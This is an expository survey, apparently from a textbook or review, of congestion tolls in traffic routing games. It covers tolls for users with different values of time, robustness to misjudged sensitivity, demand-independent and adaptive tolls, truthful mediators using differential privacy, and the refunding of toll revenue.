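One way to calculate the tolls is to find the routing with the lowest total travel time and fix each link's latency at its value in that routing. A linear program then assigns users to routes to minimize the total value of their travel time, without putting more traffic on any link than the first routing does. The toll on each link is the amount this total would fall if the link could take one more unit of traffic.

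In the ten-driver example, road B has five places with a travel time of 5 minutes. The program gives them to the two $3 drivers and three of the $1 drivers. One more place would save another $1 driver 5 minutes, so the toll is $5. The calculation also shows that tolls aimed at plain travel time still take the value of time into account, because they fix how much traffic each link has and, within those limits, users sort themselves so that the time they spend costs them as little as possible.

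As with identical users, the valid tolls satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so the operator can choose the ones that raise the least revenue. But the operator has to calculate the lowest cost of reaching each point separately for each type of user.

The linear program works equally well if users have different origins and destinations. In 2004, Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, and separately Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, extended the theorem to such networks. Brown and Marden, in *Studies on Robust Social Influence Mechanisms*, stress that to calculate these tolls the operator has to know the network, the latency functions, the demand and the users' values of time.

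### Drivers who react more or less than expected

Suppose the operator does not know how users weigh money against time. In the ten-driver example, let x be the current traffic on road B, and let the toll on B equal x minutes, converted to money at the operator's assumed value of time. If drivers count the toll as s times that many minutes, they join B until x + sx = 10. The table compares this toll with a fixed toll of 5 minutes.

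| How drivers count the toll | Drivers on B, toll of x | Total time | Drivers on B, toll of 5 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At half its value | 6.7 | 77.8 | 7.5 | 81.3 |
| At its full value | 5 | 75 | 5 | 75 |
| At double its value | 3.3 | 77.8 | 0 | 100 |

The toll that varies with traffic is less sensitive to error, because it falls when drivers overreact and leave the road. Even if the error is a factor of two in either direction, the toll achieves almost all of the possible reduction from the 100 minutes without a toll. The same holds for a mixed group in which drivers count the toll at anything from half to double its value, since the traffic on B stays between 3.3 and 6.7.

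When traffic is light, however, the same toll can increase total travel time. If only five drivers travel, all of them should take road B, and without a toll they do, for a total of 25 minutes. If they count the toll at double its value, only 3.3 of them take it and the total rises to 27.8 minutes.

### Networks where local tolls do harm

In more complicated networks, tolls can do harm even if nobody overreacts. Brown and Marden give an example with two units of traffic in which tolls raise total travel time from 4 to 5. The network consists of Braess's network and a separate road from s to t that always takes 3. Without tolls, each outer route carries one unit and every trip takes 2, which is optimal.

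The marginal-cost tolls apply to the two links with latency x. Half of the traffic counts the tolls in full and half ignores them. The users who ignore the tolls take the middle link, so they use both tolled links and have a total delay of 2. The other users would now face a delay of 2 and a toll of 1 on an outer route, so they do no worse on the separate road, which takes 3. When they move there, the users who ignore the tolls can use both tolled links instead of one, but they still do not arrive any sooner.

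Tolls can increase total travel time even when no one ignores them completely. In a variant, the two outer links with constant latency take 1.125 instead of 1, and half of the traffic counts tolls at an eighth of their value. The tolls then raise total travel time from 4.5 to 5.

Brown and Marden studied tolls that the operator calculates from a link's own latency function and traffic. They proved that if such a toll improves the worst case over all networks, it makes travel time worse than no toll for some combination of network and users. The theorem assumes that the operator cannot rule out users who are almost indifferent to money.

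The proof first looks at simple networks where traffic is already optimal without tolls, so that a harmless toll must not change it. For example, suppose one route is a single link and the other consists of two links in a row whose latencies add up to the same amount. Traffic should split evenly, so the toll on the single link has to equal the sum of the tolls on the other two. A few conditions like this rule out everything except tolls of the form

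aℓ(f) + b fℓ′(f),

where a and b are constants. If b is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time and never changes anyone's choice of route. If b is positive, a version of the network above shows that the toll can do harm.

Parallel roads are an exception. Brown and Marden proved that a toll of this form never increases total travel time on them, whatever the mix of users, as long as b is not too large compared with a. If a is zero, the toll is a scaled-down marginal-cost toll, and the condition is that even the users most sensitive to money must not overreact to it. So if drivers count tolls at anything from half to double their value, the safe toll on road B is x/2 instead of x. Five drivers on a quiet day would then all stay on B.

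The safe toll can leave total travel time longer than necessary. With ten drivers who all count the toll at half its value, it leaves eight of them on B, and total travel time is 84 minutes instead of 77.8. Brown and Marden also show that, on general networks, the toll of this form with the best worst-case guarantee performs worst on networks where no toll would have been better, even if all users have the same sensitivity.

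### Very large tolls

If there is a known lower limit on how much users care about money, the operator can get close to the optimum on any network by charging enough. Brown and Marden propose a toll of

κ(ℓ(f) + fℓ′(f)),

where κ is a large number. A user's cost then consists mostly of the toll, and the toll is proportional to the link's marginal cost. Users disagree about how much a dollar is worth, but they all prefer the route with the lowest toll, which is also the route with the lowest marginal cost.

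In the ten-driver example with κ = 10, the toll is worth 100 minutes on road A and 20x minutes on road B. If drivers count tolls at between half and double their value, between 5.1 and 5.5 of them take road B, and total travel time is at most 0.3 percent above the optimum. But each driver must pay the equivalent of at least 100 minutes for a trip that takes no more than 10. Brown and Marden acknowledge that such tolls may be impossible for technical or political reasons.

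In the opposite approach, the operator divides each user's toll by that user's sensitivity to money. Users would then react as if they all valued time equally, but the operator would need to know the right price for each person. Even sorting users into rough groups might help.

### Whether to study the roads or the drivers

An operator with a limited budget might want to know whether studying the network or the users is more useful. Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2019), in *Utilizing Information Optimally to Influence Distributed Network Routing*, compare the two for two parallel roads with linear latencies. In their main example, the users most sensitive to money count a dollar ten times as heavily as the least sensitive, and the operator knows this range. The operator multiplies the marginal-cost toll by the factor that gives the best guarantee.

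| What else the operator knows | Highest ratio of total travel time to the optimum |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.176 |
| Average sensitivity | 1.139 |
| The network | 1.090 |
| Both | 1.049 |

Without tolls, the ratio can be as high as 1.333. Knowing the network reduces the worst case by more than twice as much as knowing the average sensitivity, because very different groups of users can have the same average. If sensitivities range from 1 to 10, an average of 5.5 could mean that everyone is at 5.5 or that half are at each extreme. But if the average is close to 1 or 10, almost everyone must be close to that end of the range, and knowing the average then helps more than knowing the network.

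An operator who knows the network but not the average can usually do best by setting the toll for a user at the geometric mean of the range, here √10, or about 3.2. An operator who knows neither should set a lower toll, suited to a sensitivity of about 4.4, to limit the harm on roads that need little or no toll. For the operator who knows the network, Ferguson and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

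(4/3) × (1 − √q/(1 + √q)²),

where q is the lowest sensitivity divided by the highest. If users count tolls at anything from half to double their value, q is 1/4 and the bound is 1.037. The ten-driver example reaches this bound, since 77.8/75 is also 1.037.

It is not known whether these figures apply to larger networks. Ferguson and colleagues also leave open whether an operator who knows the network could do better with a different form of toll. If so, knowing the network would help even more than the table shows.

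### Travelers who can stay at home

So far, we have assumed that everyone must travel. If people can stay at home, minimizing total travel time is no longer a sensible goal, because the operator could reduce it to zero by closing the road. A better goal is to maximize the total value of the trips people make minus the cost of the time those trips take.

In the one-road example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, a July 2026 paper, a marginal-cost toll limits travel to the third of potential travelers who value the trip most, down from the top half without a toll. There is one unit of potential travelers, and the trip takes time x when x of them use the road. Their values for the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in the same units as travel time. Without a toll, the trips people make are worth a total of 3/8 and take a total time of 1/4, for a net benefit of 1/8.

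With the toll, the trips are worth 5/18 and take 1/9 in total, so the net benefit rises to 1/6, counting the toll as a transfer. The people who no longer travel valued their trips at less than their own travel time plus the delay they caused others.

The result depends on what the trips are worth. If the values are spread between 2 and 3 instead, everyone travels with or without the toll, because the delay and toll on the full road add up to at most 2. This is also the best outcome, so the toll is unnecessary.

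If the road has room for only half of these travelers, the toll must also limit how many of them travel. The paper's revised version shows that the right charge is 2, made up of a marginal-cost toll of 1/2 and a fee of 3/2 for the limited space. Adding the travel time of 1/2 brings the total cost of a trip to 2.5, so exactly half of them travel, the ones who value the trip most.

Marginal-cost tolls work here even though people value their trips differently, because they all value time equally. The delay a traveler causes others costs the same no matter who the traveler is, and each person can compare their own benefit with the full cost of the trip. If people also value time differently, a toll weighted by the average value of time among travelers on each link still supports the routing with the highest net benefit.

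The same reasoning applies when people choose where to go. In another of the paper's examples, nine units of travelers choose between two destinations, and the values they put on each are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 3. With x units of traffic, the road to the first destination takes 33 + 6x and the road to the second takes 4x. Without tolls, only 0.5 units go to the first destination, a trip that takes 36, and the other 8.5 go to the second, a trip that takes 34. Marginal-cost tolls of 12 on the first road and 28 on the second raise traffic to the first destination to 2 units. Total travel time falls from 307 to 286. The total value of the destinations people reach also rises, from 14.7 to 16.8, because without tolls many people who preferred the first destination went to the second to save time.

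## Setting tolls without knowing the demand

To calculate a fixed marginal-cost toll, an operator has to know how many people will travel and where they are going. Demand changes from day to day, and people may not want to reveal their trips. The operator can look for tolls that are right at every level of demand, charge in proportion to measured delays, adjust tolls by trial and error, or ask users about their trips in a way that gives them little reason to lie.

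### Tolls that suit every demand

In the ten-driver example, the 5-minute toll on road B is right however many drivers turn up. With five or fewer, the trip and the toll together never exceed the 10 minutes on road A, so everyone takes B, which is optimal. With more than five, drivers join B until it takes 5 minutes, and the rest use A.

Other fixed tolls can do harm if demand is lower than expected. In Braess's network, an operator who expects two units of traffic would charge 1 on each of the two links with latency x. If only half a unit arrives, everyone avoids the middle link to pay one toll instead of two, and the trip takes 5/4. Without tolls, everyone would take the middle route and arrive in 1, the best possible time. A single toll of 1/2 on the middle link supports the optimum at every demand.

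Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that such demand-independent tolls exist in any network where each link's latency has the form t + ax^β, with the same exponent β on every link. The empty-link travel time t and the coefficient a can differ between links. The standard road formula meets this condition if every link uses the same exponent, usually 4.

To see why, note that the marginal cost of such a link is t + (β + 1)ax^β. Suppose the operator pays everyone who uses the link a subsidy worth

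β/(β + 1) × t.

A user's cost on the link is then t/(β + 1) + ax^β, which is the marginal cost divided by β + 1. This holds at every level of traffic, so the route with the lowest cost to the user also has the lowest marginal cost, and the equilibrium is optimal at every demand. The subsidy doesn't depend on the traffic or the road's capacity, so the operator needs only the exponent and the travel times on empty roads.

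With an exponent of 4, the subsidy on a road that takes 10 minutes when empty would be worth 8 minutes. To avoid paying such subsidies, the operator can raise the charge on every route between the same two points by the same amount without changing anyone's choice of route. In the ten-driver example, the exponent is 1, so the subsidy is 5 minutes on A and nothing on B. Adding 5 minutes to both charges leaves a toll of 5 minutes on B and none on A.

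A larger network needs one more adjustment, which works if traffic cannot go in circles. The operator numbers the points so that every link leads to a higher number, then raises the charge on each link in proportion to how far it advances in the numbering. All routes between the same two points advance equally far, so the increase is the same on each and does not affect how users choose between them. In Braess's network, we can number s, v, w and t from 1 to 4. The two links with constant latency each have a subsidy of 1/2 and advance two steps. A charge of 1/4 per step cancels these subsidies and leaves tolls of 1/4 on the other three links.

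If traffic can go in circles, some tolls may have to be negative. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe a network with links in both directions between two intermediate points, u and v. The optimum uses the link from v to u when traffic is light and the link from u to v when it is heavy. Tolls that produce the optimum in both cases must add up to −3/2 on these two links, so the operator has to pay the users of at least one of them. In a network with a single origin and destination, however, the operator can always choose demand-independent tolls that do not lose money overall.

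The exponent has to be the same on every road for fixed tolls to work at every level of demand. Suppose one road takes x with x units of traffic and another takes 1 + y² with y units. When the optimum uses both, their marginal costs are equal, so 2x = 1 + 3y². Users are indifferent between the roads at this split only if the toll on the first is (1 − y²)/2 higher than on the second. This difference is 1/2 when the second road is just coming into use and zero when it carries one unit, so no fixed tolls are right at both levels of demand. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also proved that if a smooth, rising latency function with convex total delay is not a constant plus a multiple of a power, demand-independent tolls fail to exist for some pair of parallel roads, one with that latency and the other taking a constant amount longer.

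Where these tolls exist, they make the optimum stable without any reports from users. The proof applies to the small-user model and assumes that everyone values time equally.

An operator whose tolls were set for an earlier level of demand could also try to correct them. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) adds a correction calculated from the network's structure, its latency functions and the old demand. If the correction is closer to the required change in tolls than zero is, it lowers the upper bound on the excess delay, but not necessarily the delay itself. The operator needs to know the optimal tolls to find the best size for the correction.

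### Charging for measured delay

A toll that follows current traffic does not require an estimate of demand, but the operator still needs to know how quickly each link's travel time rises with traffic. *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) proposed a simpler rule, delta-tolling. The toll on each link is a constant β times the delay, which is the current travel time minus the travel time on the empty link.

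Under the standard formula for travel time on a road, the marginal-cost toll is four times the delay, whatever the road's length or capacity. With β = 4, delta-tolling therefore charges the marginal-cost toll for current traffic, even though the operator measures only travel times. If another formula describes the roads better, delta-tolling only approximates the marginal-cost toll.

Tolls based on past delays can make traffic swing back and forth. In the ten-driver example, latency on B is linear, so β should be 1. Suppose the operator sets each day's toll equal to the previous day's delay. With no toll on the first day, the delay on B is 10 minutes. The toll on the second day is 10, which sends everyone to A. B is then empty, so the toll returns to zero on the third day and the cycle repeats without saving any time.

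To dampen these swings, Sharon and colleagues combine the new toll with the old one:

new toll = R × β × (measured time − empty-road time) + (1 − R) × old toll,

where R is between 0 and 1. One option is to lower R over time so that the toll equals the average of all the daily tolls that the rule would have set without smoothing. In the example, the toll on the third day is then the average of 10 and 0. Five drivers take B, the delay is 5 minutes, and the toll stays at 5.

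*Network-Wide Adaptive Tolling for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Sharon, Levin and colleagues, 2017) proved that if the tolls stop changing, traffic is optimal. It also proved that once traffic is optimal, it stays optimal even if the tolls are still changing. Both results assume constant demand, the standard road formula and the right value of β. Sharon and colleagues conjecture that averaged tolls always settle, but have not proved it.

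They tested the rule on the road networks of Sioux Falls, with 76 links, and downtown Austin, with 1,247 links. The table gives the average travel time in minutes.

| Network and traffic model | No toll | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, standard formula | 20.74 | 20.09 | 19.98 | 19.95 | 19.96 |
| Sioux Falls, with queues | 24.74 | 20.28 | 20.08 | 19.92 | 20.26 |
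| Austin, standard formula | 21.92 | 21.81 | 21.79 | 21.78 | 21.79 |
| Austin, with queues | 20.67 | 16.06 | 15.64 | 15.82 | 17.39 |

With the standard formula and β = 4, the tolls reached the known optimum after 11 rounds in Sioux Falls and 27 in Austin. But the optimum was only about 4 percent better than no toll in Sioux Falls and less than 1 percent better in Austin.

The model with queues updates traffic every few seconds, and its drivers can change route at every intersection. The best tolls lowered average travel time by 19 percent in Sioux Falls and 24 percent in Austin. Sharon and colleagues report these savings as 24 and 32 percent because they divide by the travel time with tolls rather than without. They attribute the larger gains to queues that spill back from full roads and block the roads behind them, an effect the standard formula leaves out.

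The results depended little on β but heavily on R. In the model with queues, the best R was about 0.0001, and values near 1 gave worse results than no tolls. The simulated drivers knew every toll, always chose the cheapest route, and could not change their destination or departure time.

In an earlier study, Sharon, Hanna and colleagues tested delta-tolling in a simulator that models individual vehicles. Delta-tolling reduced average travel time by up to 35 percent compared with no tolls and by up to 17 percent compared with the best previous tolling scheme.

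Delta-tolling requires no reports. The proof that stable tolls are optimal treats traffic as a continuous flow, whereas the simulations with queues had a finite number of trips, 28,835 in Sioux Falls and 62,836 in Austin.

### Raising and lowering tolls by trial and error

An operator can also manage without a formula for travel times by observing only how much traffic each road carries. Jalota and colleagues study roads with a fixed travel time and a fixed capacity. After each period, such as a day, the operator updates the toll on every road:

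new toll = old toll + γ × (traffic − capacity),

where γ sets the size of the steps. If the result is negative, the toll is zero. The toll therefore rises on overcrowded roads and falls on roads with spare room.

We can apply this to the earlier example, in which three users value a minute at $3, $2 and $1. Road 1 takes 10 minutes and has room for one user, and road 2 takes 20 minutes and has room for all. Suppose γ is $6. Without a toll, all three users take road 1, which is two more than it can hold, so the toll rises to $12. The $1 user then switches to road 2. Road 1 still has one user too many, so the toll rises to $18 and then to $24, when the $2 user also switches. Traffic now equals capacity, so the toll stays at $24. The operator has found a toll that supports the optimum without learning what anyone's time is worth.

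The rule works because the right toll on a full road equals the amount by which one more place would reduce the total cost. While too many users want the road, a place on it is worth more than the toll. The updates are gradient descent steps on the dual of the operator's problem, a second optimization problem whose variables are the tolls.

In the general version, users' trips and values of time vary randomly from one period to the next, so the best tolls vary too. Jalota and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is the total cost over T periods minus the total cost an operator could have achieved by knowing every user's trip and value of time in advance. They also measure how far traffic exceeds capacity over the T periods. With γ = 1/√T, the expected value of each measure is at most a constant times √T. The bound on each measure's average per period therefore shrinks in proportion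 to 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many periods.

They also proved that no other method can guarantee regret of a lower order than √T. Their proof uses one road with room for one user per period and two potential users. In each period, either both badly want to travel or neither cares, with equal probability. The capacity limit applies to the total over all T periods, so empty places in one period make up for overcrowding in another. The road has T places in total, and on average T users want one. But the actual number varies by an amount of order √T, and when it is above T, some users have to stay at home.

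The number of periods matters more than the number of users. The upper bound on regret grows with the square of the number of users and capacities, while the cost of travel grows only in proportion to them. If users and capacities both double, the operator needs four times as many periods for the same guarantee relative to total cost.

Jalota and colleagues tested the rule on the Sioux Falls network, with values of time from about $5 to $100 an hour. They halved the usual demand so that the roads could carry everyone. Over many periods, the rule led to lower costs and less overcrowding than fixed tolls based on average values of time. The average toll after 1,000 periods was about $0.75, and most roads had no toll. A simpler rule that always changed tolls by $0.10 had only slightly higher regret, but traffic exceeded capacity by 8 percent.

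Regret in one of the tests was negative, meaning that the total cost was lower than that of the optimum used for comparison. This happened because more users took the fast roads than capacity allowed, and travel times in the model do not rise with traffic. On real roads, the extra traffic would cause delays, so the test does not show how much travel time the rule would save. Jalota and colleagues leave the case where travel time depends on traffic to future research.

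The rule doesn't require users to report anything, so they can't misreport. But its guarantee relies on users choosing the route with the lowest combined delay and toll each day, without trying to influence later tolls.

*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) studies an operator who does not know how latency rises with traffic on each link. The operator sets tolls, waits for users to reach equilibrium, and observes the traffic and travel time on each link. These observations give each link's latency only at traffic levels that have occurred, so the algorithm joins the known points with straight lines to approximate the marginal-cost toll. To learn about other levels, it chooses tolls that bring users to the point of switching routes, where a slight further adjustment changes the traffic on at least one link whose latency is still poorly known.

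The algorithm comes within ε of the optimum after a number of rounds proportional to

sF²/ε,

where F is the number of links and s limits how quickly the slope of a latency function can change. Total traffic is 1 and no latency exceeds 1. For a network with 76 links, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 57,760 rounds, or 158 years at one round a day, before including the constant factor. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and an operator who already knows roughly how the roads behave should need far less time.

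### When users are learning too

Users may not reach equilibrium before the operator next changes the tolls. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose that the operator move each toll a small part of the way toward the current marginal-cost toll:

new toll = (1 − b) × old toll + b × xℓ′(x),

where x is the current traffic and b is small. Users can adjust their routes in many different ways, as long as they would reach equilibrium if the tolls stayed fixed. If both tolls and traffic stop changing, each toll equals xℓ′(x) at the equilibrium traffic, so the routing is optimal.

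A more obvious approach is to try small changes in the tolls and keep those that reduce total travel time, but this can get stuck. If the toll on road B in the ten-driver example is 12 minutes, everyone takes A, and slightly raising or lowering the toll changes nothing. The rule that Maheshwari and colleagues propose would lower the toll, because a driver on an empty road delays no one else. For general networks, however, they prove convergence only when the tolls start close enough to the right values. The rule also requires the operator to know how quickly each link's travel time rises with traffic.

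When users value time differently, the operator can't calculate the right toll from traffic counts alone, because it also has to know whose time the delay wastes. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) gives this as the reason William Sandholm's earlier adaptive scheme requires all users to value time equally. The paper proposes a pricing scheme for users with different values of time that relies only on aggregate observations.

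In some networks, an operator can avoid the problem by making the toll rise steeply with traffic. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) studies a version of Braess's network. Without a toll, half of the users take the middle route and the average travel time is 8.5. The best routing leaves the middle route empty and reduces the average to 8. If the operator charges a toll on the middle route that rises with its traffic, the share of users who still take it is 1/(2 + k), where k is how steeply the toll rises, converted to travel time. If k is 18, 5 percent of users take the route. If the operator has underestimated the value of time by a factor of two, k is really 9 and about 9 percent take it.

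Travelers may also know only the routes they have tried. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) models people who learn from their own trips and weigh the cost of trying an unfamiliar route against its future benefits. If latencies are linear and travelers are patient enough, fixed marginal-cost tolls bring the long-run total travel time close to the optimum. Without tolls, it can be up to 4/3 of the optimum. In a two-route example, the tolls reduce total travel time from 1/2 to 7/16, but very impatient travelers never try one of the routes. The operator needs to know the optimal flow to set these tolls, but not how patient travelers are.

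In these models, users send no reports, and an operator can at best reach a stable optimum in the long run. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) adds a mediator, who recommends actions and pays players to follow them while learning about the game. The players also learn, and their average regret disappears over time. The outcome then approaches the optimum, and the average payment falls toward zero. The result covers games in general, not only routing.

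### Asking users where they are going

If users reported their trips, an operator who knows the latency functions could calculate the right tolls before anyone set out. But tolls based on reports can reward lying. Suppose only five drivers travel in the ten-driver example, and the operator sets the toll on road B to the marginal-contribution charge for the reported demand. If all five report, the toll is 4 minutes. If one does not report, the operator expects four drivers and sets a toll of 3 minutes, so the fifth driver can still take B and pay one minute less in toll.

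VCG payments would remove this incentive, but they require the operator to bill users individually and enforce their routes, and they do not generally work as link tolls. *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2018) studies what an operator can do without those powers. A mediator asks users for their origins and destinations, posts one fixed toll per link, and suggests a route to each user. Users can refuse to report, lie, or ignore the suggestion.

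A user could gain by lying if the lie lowered the tolls on their own route or led the mediator to send other users elsewhere. One report among thousands can do either, because the mediator may have to choose between two routings that are almost equally good but send most users along different roads, and a single report can tip that choice.

To prevent this, Rogers and colleagues use joint differential privacy. The mediator adds random noise to its calculations so that no single report has much effect on the tolls or on the routes suggested to others. If one user changes their report, the probability of any result for everyone else can rise by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small number δ. With ε = 0.01, the factor is about 1.01. A user's own suggested route can still depend fully on their report, because the route must lead to their destination.

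This limits what a liar can gain. Suppose all the others report honestly and follow their suggestions. A user who lies then faces almost the same mix of tolls and traffic as a user who is honest. The liar can at best choose the cheapest route under those conditions, but the mediator already suggests a nearly cheapest route to honest users. If C is the highest possible cost of a trip, a user can gain at most

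η + C(2ε + δ + p)

by lying, ignoring the suggestion, or both. Here η is the most a user could save by leaving the suggested route, and p is the probability that the mediator fails to find routes that meet this limit. Privacy alone would not be enough, because users would ignore bad suggestions even if they had no reason to lie.

The mediator calculates the tolls and routes in three steps:

1. It finds a nearly optimal routing by a noisy form of gradient descent.
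2. It adds noise to the number of users on each link and calculates the marginal-contribution charge from the result. This charge becomes the fixed toll.
3. It finds the few users who could save a lot by switching and gives them better routes. Because there are so few, the others' routes remain nearly the best available.

The population must be large because of the noise. In the second step, the typical error in the number of users on a link is m/ε, where m is the number of links and ε is the privacy level for that step. With 100 links and ε = 0.01, the error is about 10,000 users. An error that large would make the tolls useless in a small town but would matter little on links with millions of users.

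For n users, Rogers and colleagues prove that the average latency exceeds the optimum by at most about m × n^(4/5), and that a user can gain at most about m^(3/2) × n^(4/5) by misbehaving. Both bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. They hold when latency functions are convex, each additional user raises a link's latency by at most a fixed amount, and latency never exceeds n.

For a million users, n^(4/5) is about 63,000. The latency of a link can be as high as a million, so the error is about 6 percent of the maximum, or just under 4 minutes if the maximum were an hour, before multiplying by the factor for the number of links. As a share of n, the error falls with the fifth root of the number of users, so a tenfold improvement requires 100,000 times as many users.

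Rogers and colleagues point out that if a fixed network gains users and every link slows down steadily with traffic, the average latency grows in proportion to the number of users, n. The error then becomes negligible compared with the length of a trip. But the bound on what a user can gain also grows with the number of links, m, which makes the guarantee weak for real cities. Ignoring the omitted factors, the bound falls below n only when there are more than m^7.5 users, which is about 30 million for a network with ten links and more than 100 trillion for the 76 links of Sioux Falls. Actual gains from lying may be much smaller than the bound.

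The mediator thus achieves both a nearly stable optimum and nearly honest reports, but only for very large populations. Its guarantee of honesty is also weaker than that of VCG payments, which make honesty a user's best choice whatever the others report. With the mediator, honesty is nearly the best choice whatever trips the others want to make, provided that the others report their trips honestly and follow the mediator's suggestions. The model also assumes that everyone trades time for money at the same known rate, so users report where they are going but not what their time is worth.

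## Counting the payments as a cost and returning the revenue

In the ten-driver example, the toll on road B equals the value of the time drivers save, so they are no better off until the operator returns the money.

### When the money does not come back

Cole and colleagues proved that marginal-cost tolls never lower the sum of travel time and payments in networks with one origin, one destination and linear latencies.

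On a link with latency ax + b and optimal traffic g, the toll is ag, so each user there has a cost of 2ag + b. The optimal flow is therefore also the equilibrium of a network without tolls in which every latency is 2ax + b. Now take the original equilibrium without tolls, with traffic f on the link, and halve the traffic everywhere. In the network with the steeper latencies, the link takes

2a(f/2) + b = af + b,

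which is what it took originally. The halved flow is therefore an equilibrium for half the traffic, and a trip costs the same as it did originally. Restoring the other half of the traffic cannot make the trip cheaper, because the equilibrium cost between two points never falls as traffic grows. So a trip costs at least as much with the tolls as without them.

In the ten-driver example, the two costs are equal. In the six-traveler version of Braess's network, the tolls make everyone worse off, since a trip takes 92 without them and costs 116 with them (83 in delay plus 33 in tolls).

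The argument also works if every latency has the form ax^p + b with the same power p. The toll then raises the cost of a link to (p + 1)ax^p + b, and we divide the traffic by (p + 1)^(1/p) instead of 2. For the standard road formula, where p is 4, the divisor is about 1.5.

There are exceptions when latencies rise in steps. Cole and colleagues mention one that uses Braess's network, and call it contrived. In a version with ten drivers, the links from v to t and from s to w take 10 minutes. The links from s to v and from w to t take no time with up to six drivers, but 10 minutes with seven or more. The middle link takes no time for one driver and 6 minutes for more than one. All the steps are slightly sloped and rounded. Without tolls, about three drivers use the middle link and every trip takes 14 minutes. In the optimum, only one driver uses it, and the links from s to v and from w to t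 take no time. The marginal-cost toll is about 10 minutes on the middle link and zero elsewhere, so everyone's cost, including any toll, falls to 10 minutes. Cole and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when latencies are convex.

### How much any toll can save

Other tolls can help even when latencies are linear. In Braess's original network, a toll on the middle link lowers each user's cost from 2 to 3/2.

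No toll can do better than this in a linear network. At best, a toll brings about the optimum without collecting anything, and the total delay at the equilibrium without tolls is at most 4/3 times the optimal delay.

For arbitrary latencies, tolls can lower the cost by a factor of at most n/2, rounded down, where n is the number of points in the network. To prove this, Cole and colleagues order the points by their travel time from the origin without tolls. They call a link light if it carries traffic with tolls, and at least as much as without them. A light link's latency without tolls is therefore no more than its latency plus toll with them. So without tolls, a chain of light links takes at most D, the cost of a whole trip with tolls. From any position in the order, some chain of light links leads at least two places further along or to the destination. At most n/2 such chains are needed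 to reach the destination, and each adds at most D to the travel time.

Parallel roads connect only two points, so the limit for them is 1. This means no toll on parallel roads can make drivers better off on average unless the revenue is returned to them, however steeply delay rises with traffic.

### Tolls compared with road closures

A very high toll has the same effect as closing a link. Cole and colleagues proved that in a network with linear latencies, the best tolls never beat the best choice of links to close. Suppose they did in some network, and take the smallest such network. Every link in it must carry traffic, since deleting an unused link would give a smaller example. Among the best sets of tolls, choose the one with the lowest sum. Slightly lowering one of these tolls must raise the users' cost, since otherwise there would be an equally good set with a lower sum. But with linear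 latencies, small changes in a toll change the cost in proportion, so slightly raising the same toll would lower the cost, which contradicts the assumption that the tolls were the best.

With other latencies, a toll can lower drivers' costs even when no closure can. Suppose 20 drivers use Braess's network. The links from s to v and from w to t take no time with up to 15 drivers and 10 minutes with 20. The other two outer links take 10 minutes with up to five drivers and 20 minutes with noticeably more. The middle link takes no time. Without a toll, everyone takes the middle route, which takes 20 minutes. If the operator closes the middle link, ten drivers take each outer route and the trip still takes 20 minutes. If the operator instead charges a toll equivalent to 10 minutes on the middle link, ten drivers take the middle route and five take each outer route. Everyone's cost, including any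 toll, is then 10 minutes.

Finding the best tolls is hard even for linear latencies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the lowest possible, and charging nothing already guarantees 4/3. The proof embeds Braess's network in a larger one, where finding good tolls would show whether two pairs of points can be joined by two paths that never touch, a standard hard problem. If such paths exist, closing everything else gives a cost of 3/2; otherwise, the cost is at least 2 under any tolls.

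### Equal refunds

If the operator returned the revenue by refunding each driver's own toll, road B would be free again and all ten drivers would take it. The refund therefore has to be the same whichever road a driver takes.

When users are small, the operator can refund the toll revenue in equal shares without influencing their choices, because one user's choice has no noticeable effect on total revenue. *Maximizing social welfare in congestion games via redistribution* (Naroditskiy and Steinberg, 2015) proves that marginal-cost tolls with equal refunds support the optimum in any network and leave the operator with no revenue.

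With a finite number of users, returning the revenue can add an equilibrium with a longer total travel time. Suppose ten drivers share the revenue equally, and the marginal-contribution charge on B is x − 1 minutes when x drivers use it. With five drivers on B, the revenue is 20 minutes and each of the ten gets 2 back. With six, the revenue is 30 and each gets 3. When five drivers are on B, a driver on A has a net cost of 10 − 2 = 8 minutes. Moving to B would mean 6 minutes of travel plus a charge of 5, minus a refund of 3, which is also 8. Six drivers on B is therefore also an equilibrium, with a total travel time of 76 minutes instead of 75.

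Equal refunds also give users a reason to lie about their value of time. In the earlier example with room for one user on the fast road, three users value a minute at $3, $2 and $1, and the first pays $20. If the operator splits the $20 equally, each gets $6.67. The second user could report $2.90 instead of $2, which would raise the first user's payment to $29 and everyone's refund to $9.67.

### Why a truthful mechanism cannot return everything

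VCG payments stay truthful only if each user's refund depends solely on the other users' reports. Naroditskiy and Steinberg note that impossibility theorems by Green and Laffont (1977) and Holmström (1979) also apply to congestion. In general, no truthful mechanism can always choose the best outcome and also return all the money.

An example with two users shows the conflict. They compete for one place on a road that saves 10 minutes, and the winner pays what the time is worth to the loser. Each user reports a value of either $1 or $2 a minute, so the payment is $20 if both report $2 and $10 otherwise. Each user has one refund for when the other reports $1 and another for when the other reports $2, which makes four refunds to set.

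If both report $1, the two refunds that apply must add up to $10. If both report $2, the other two must add up to $20, so all four must add up to $30. The two cases in which the reports differ also use each of the four refunds once. The payment is $10 in each of those cases, so the four refunds would have to add up to $20. No set of refunds satisfies both conditions.

### Returning most of a VCG surplus

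Naroditskiy and Steinberg study a rule that Bailey proposed in 1997 and Cavallo generalized in 2006. Each of n users receives 1/n of the revenue that VCG payments would have raised without that user. Users cannot affect their own refunds, so truthful reporting remains each user's best strategy.

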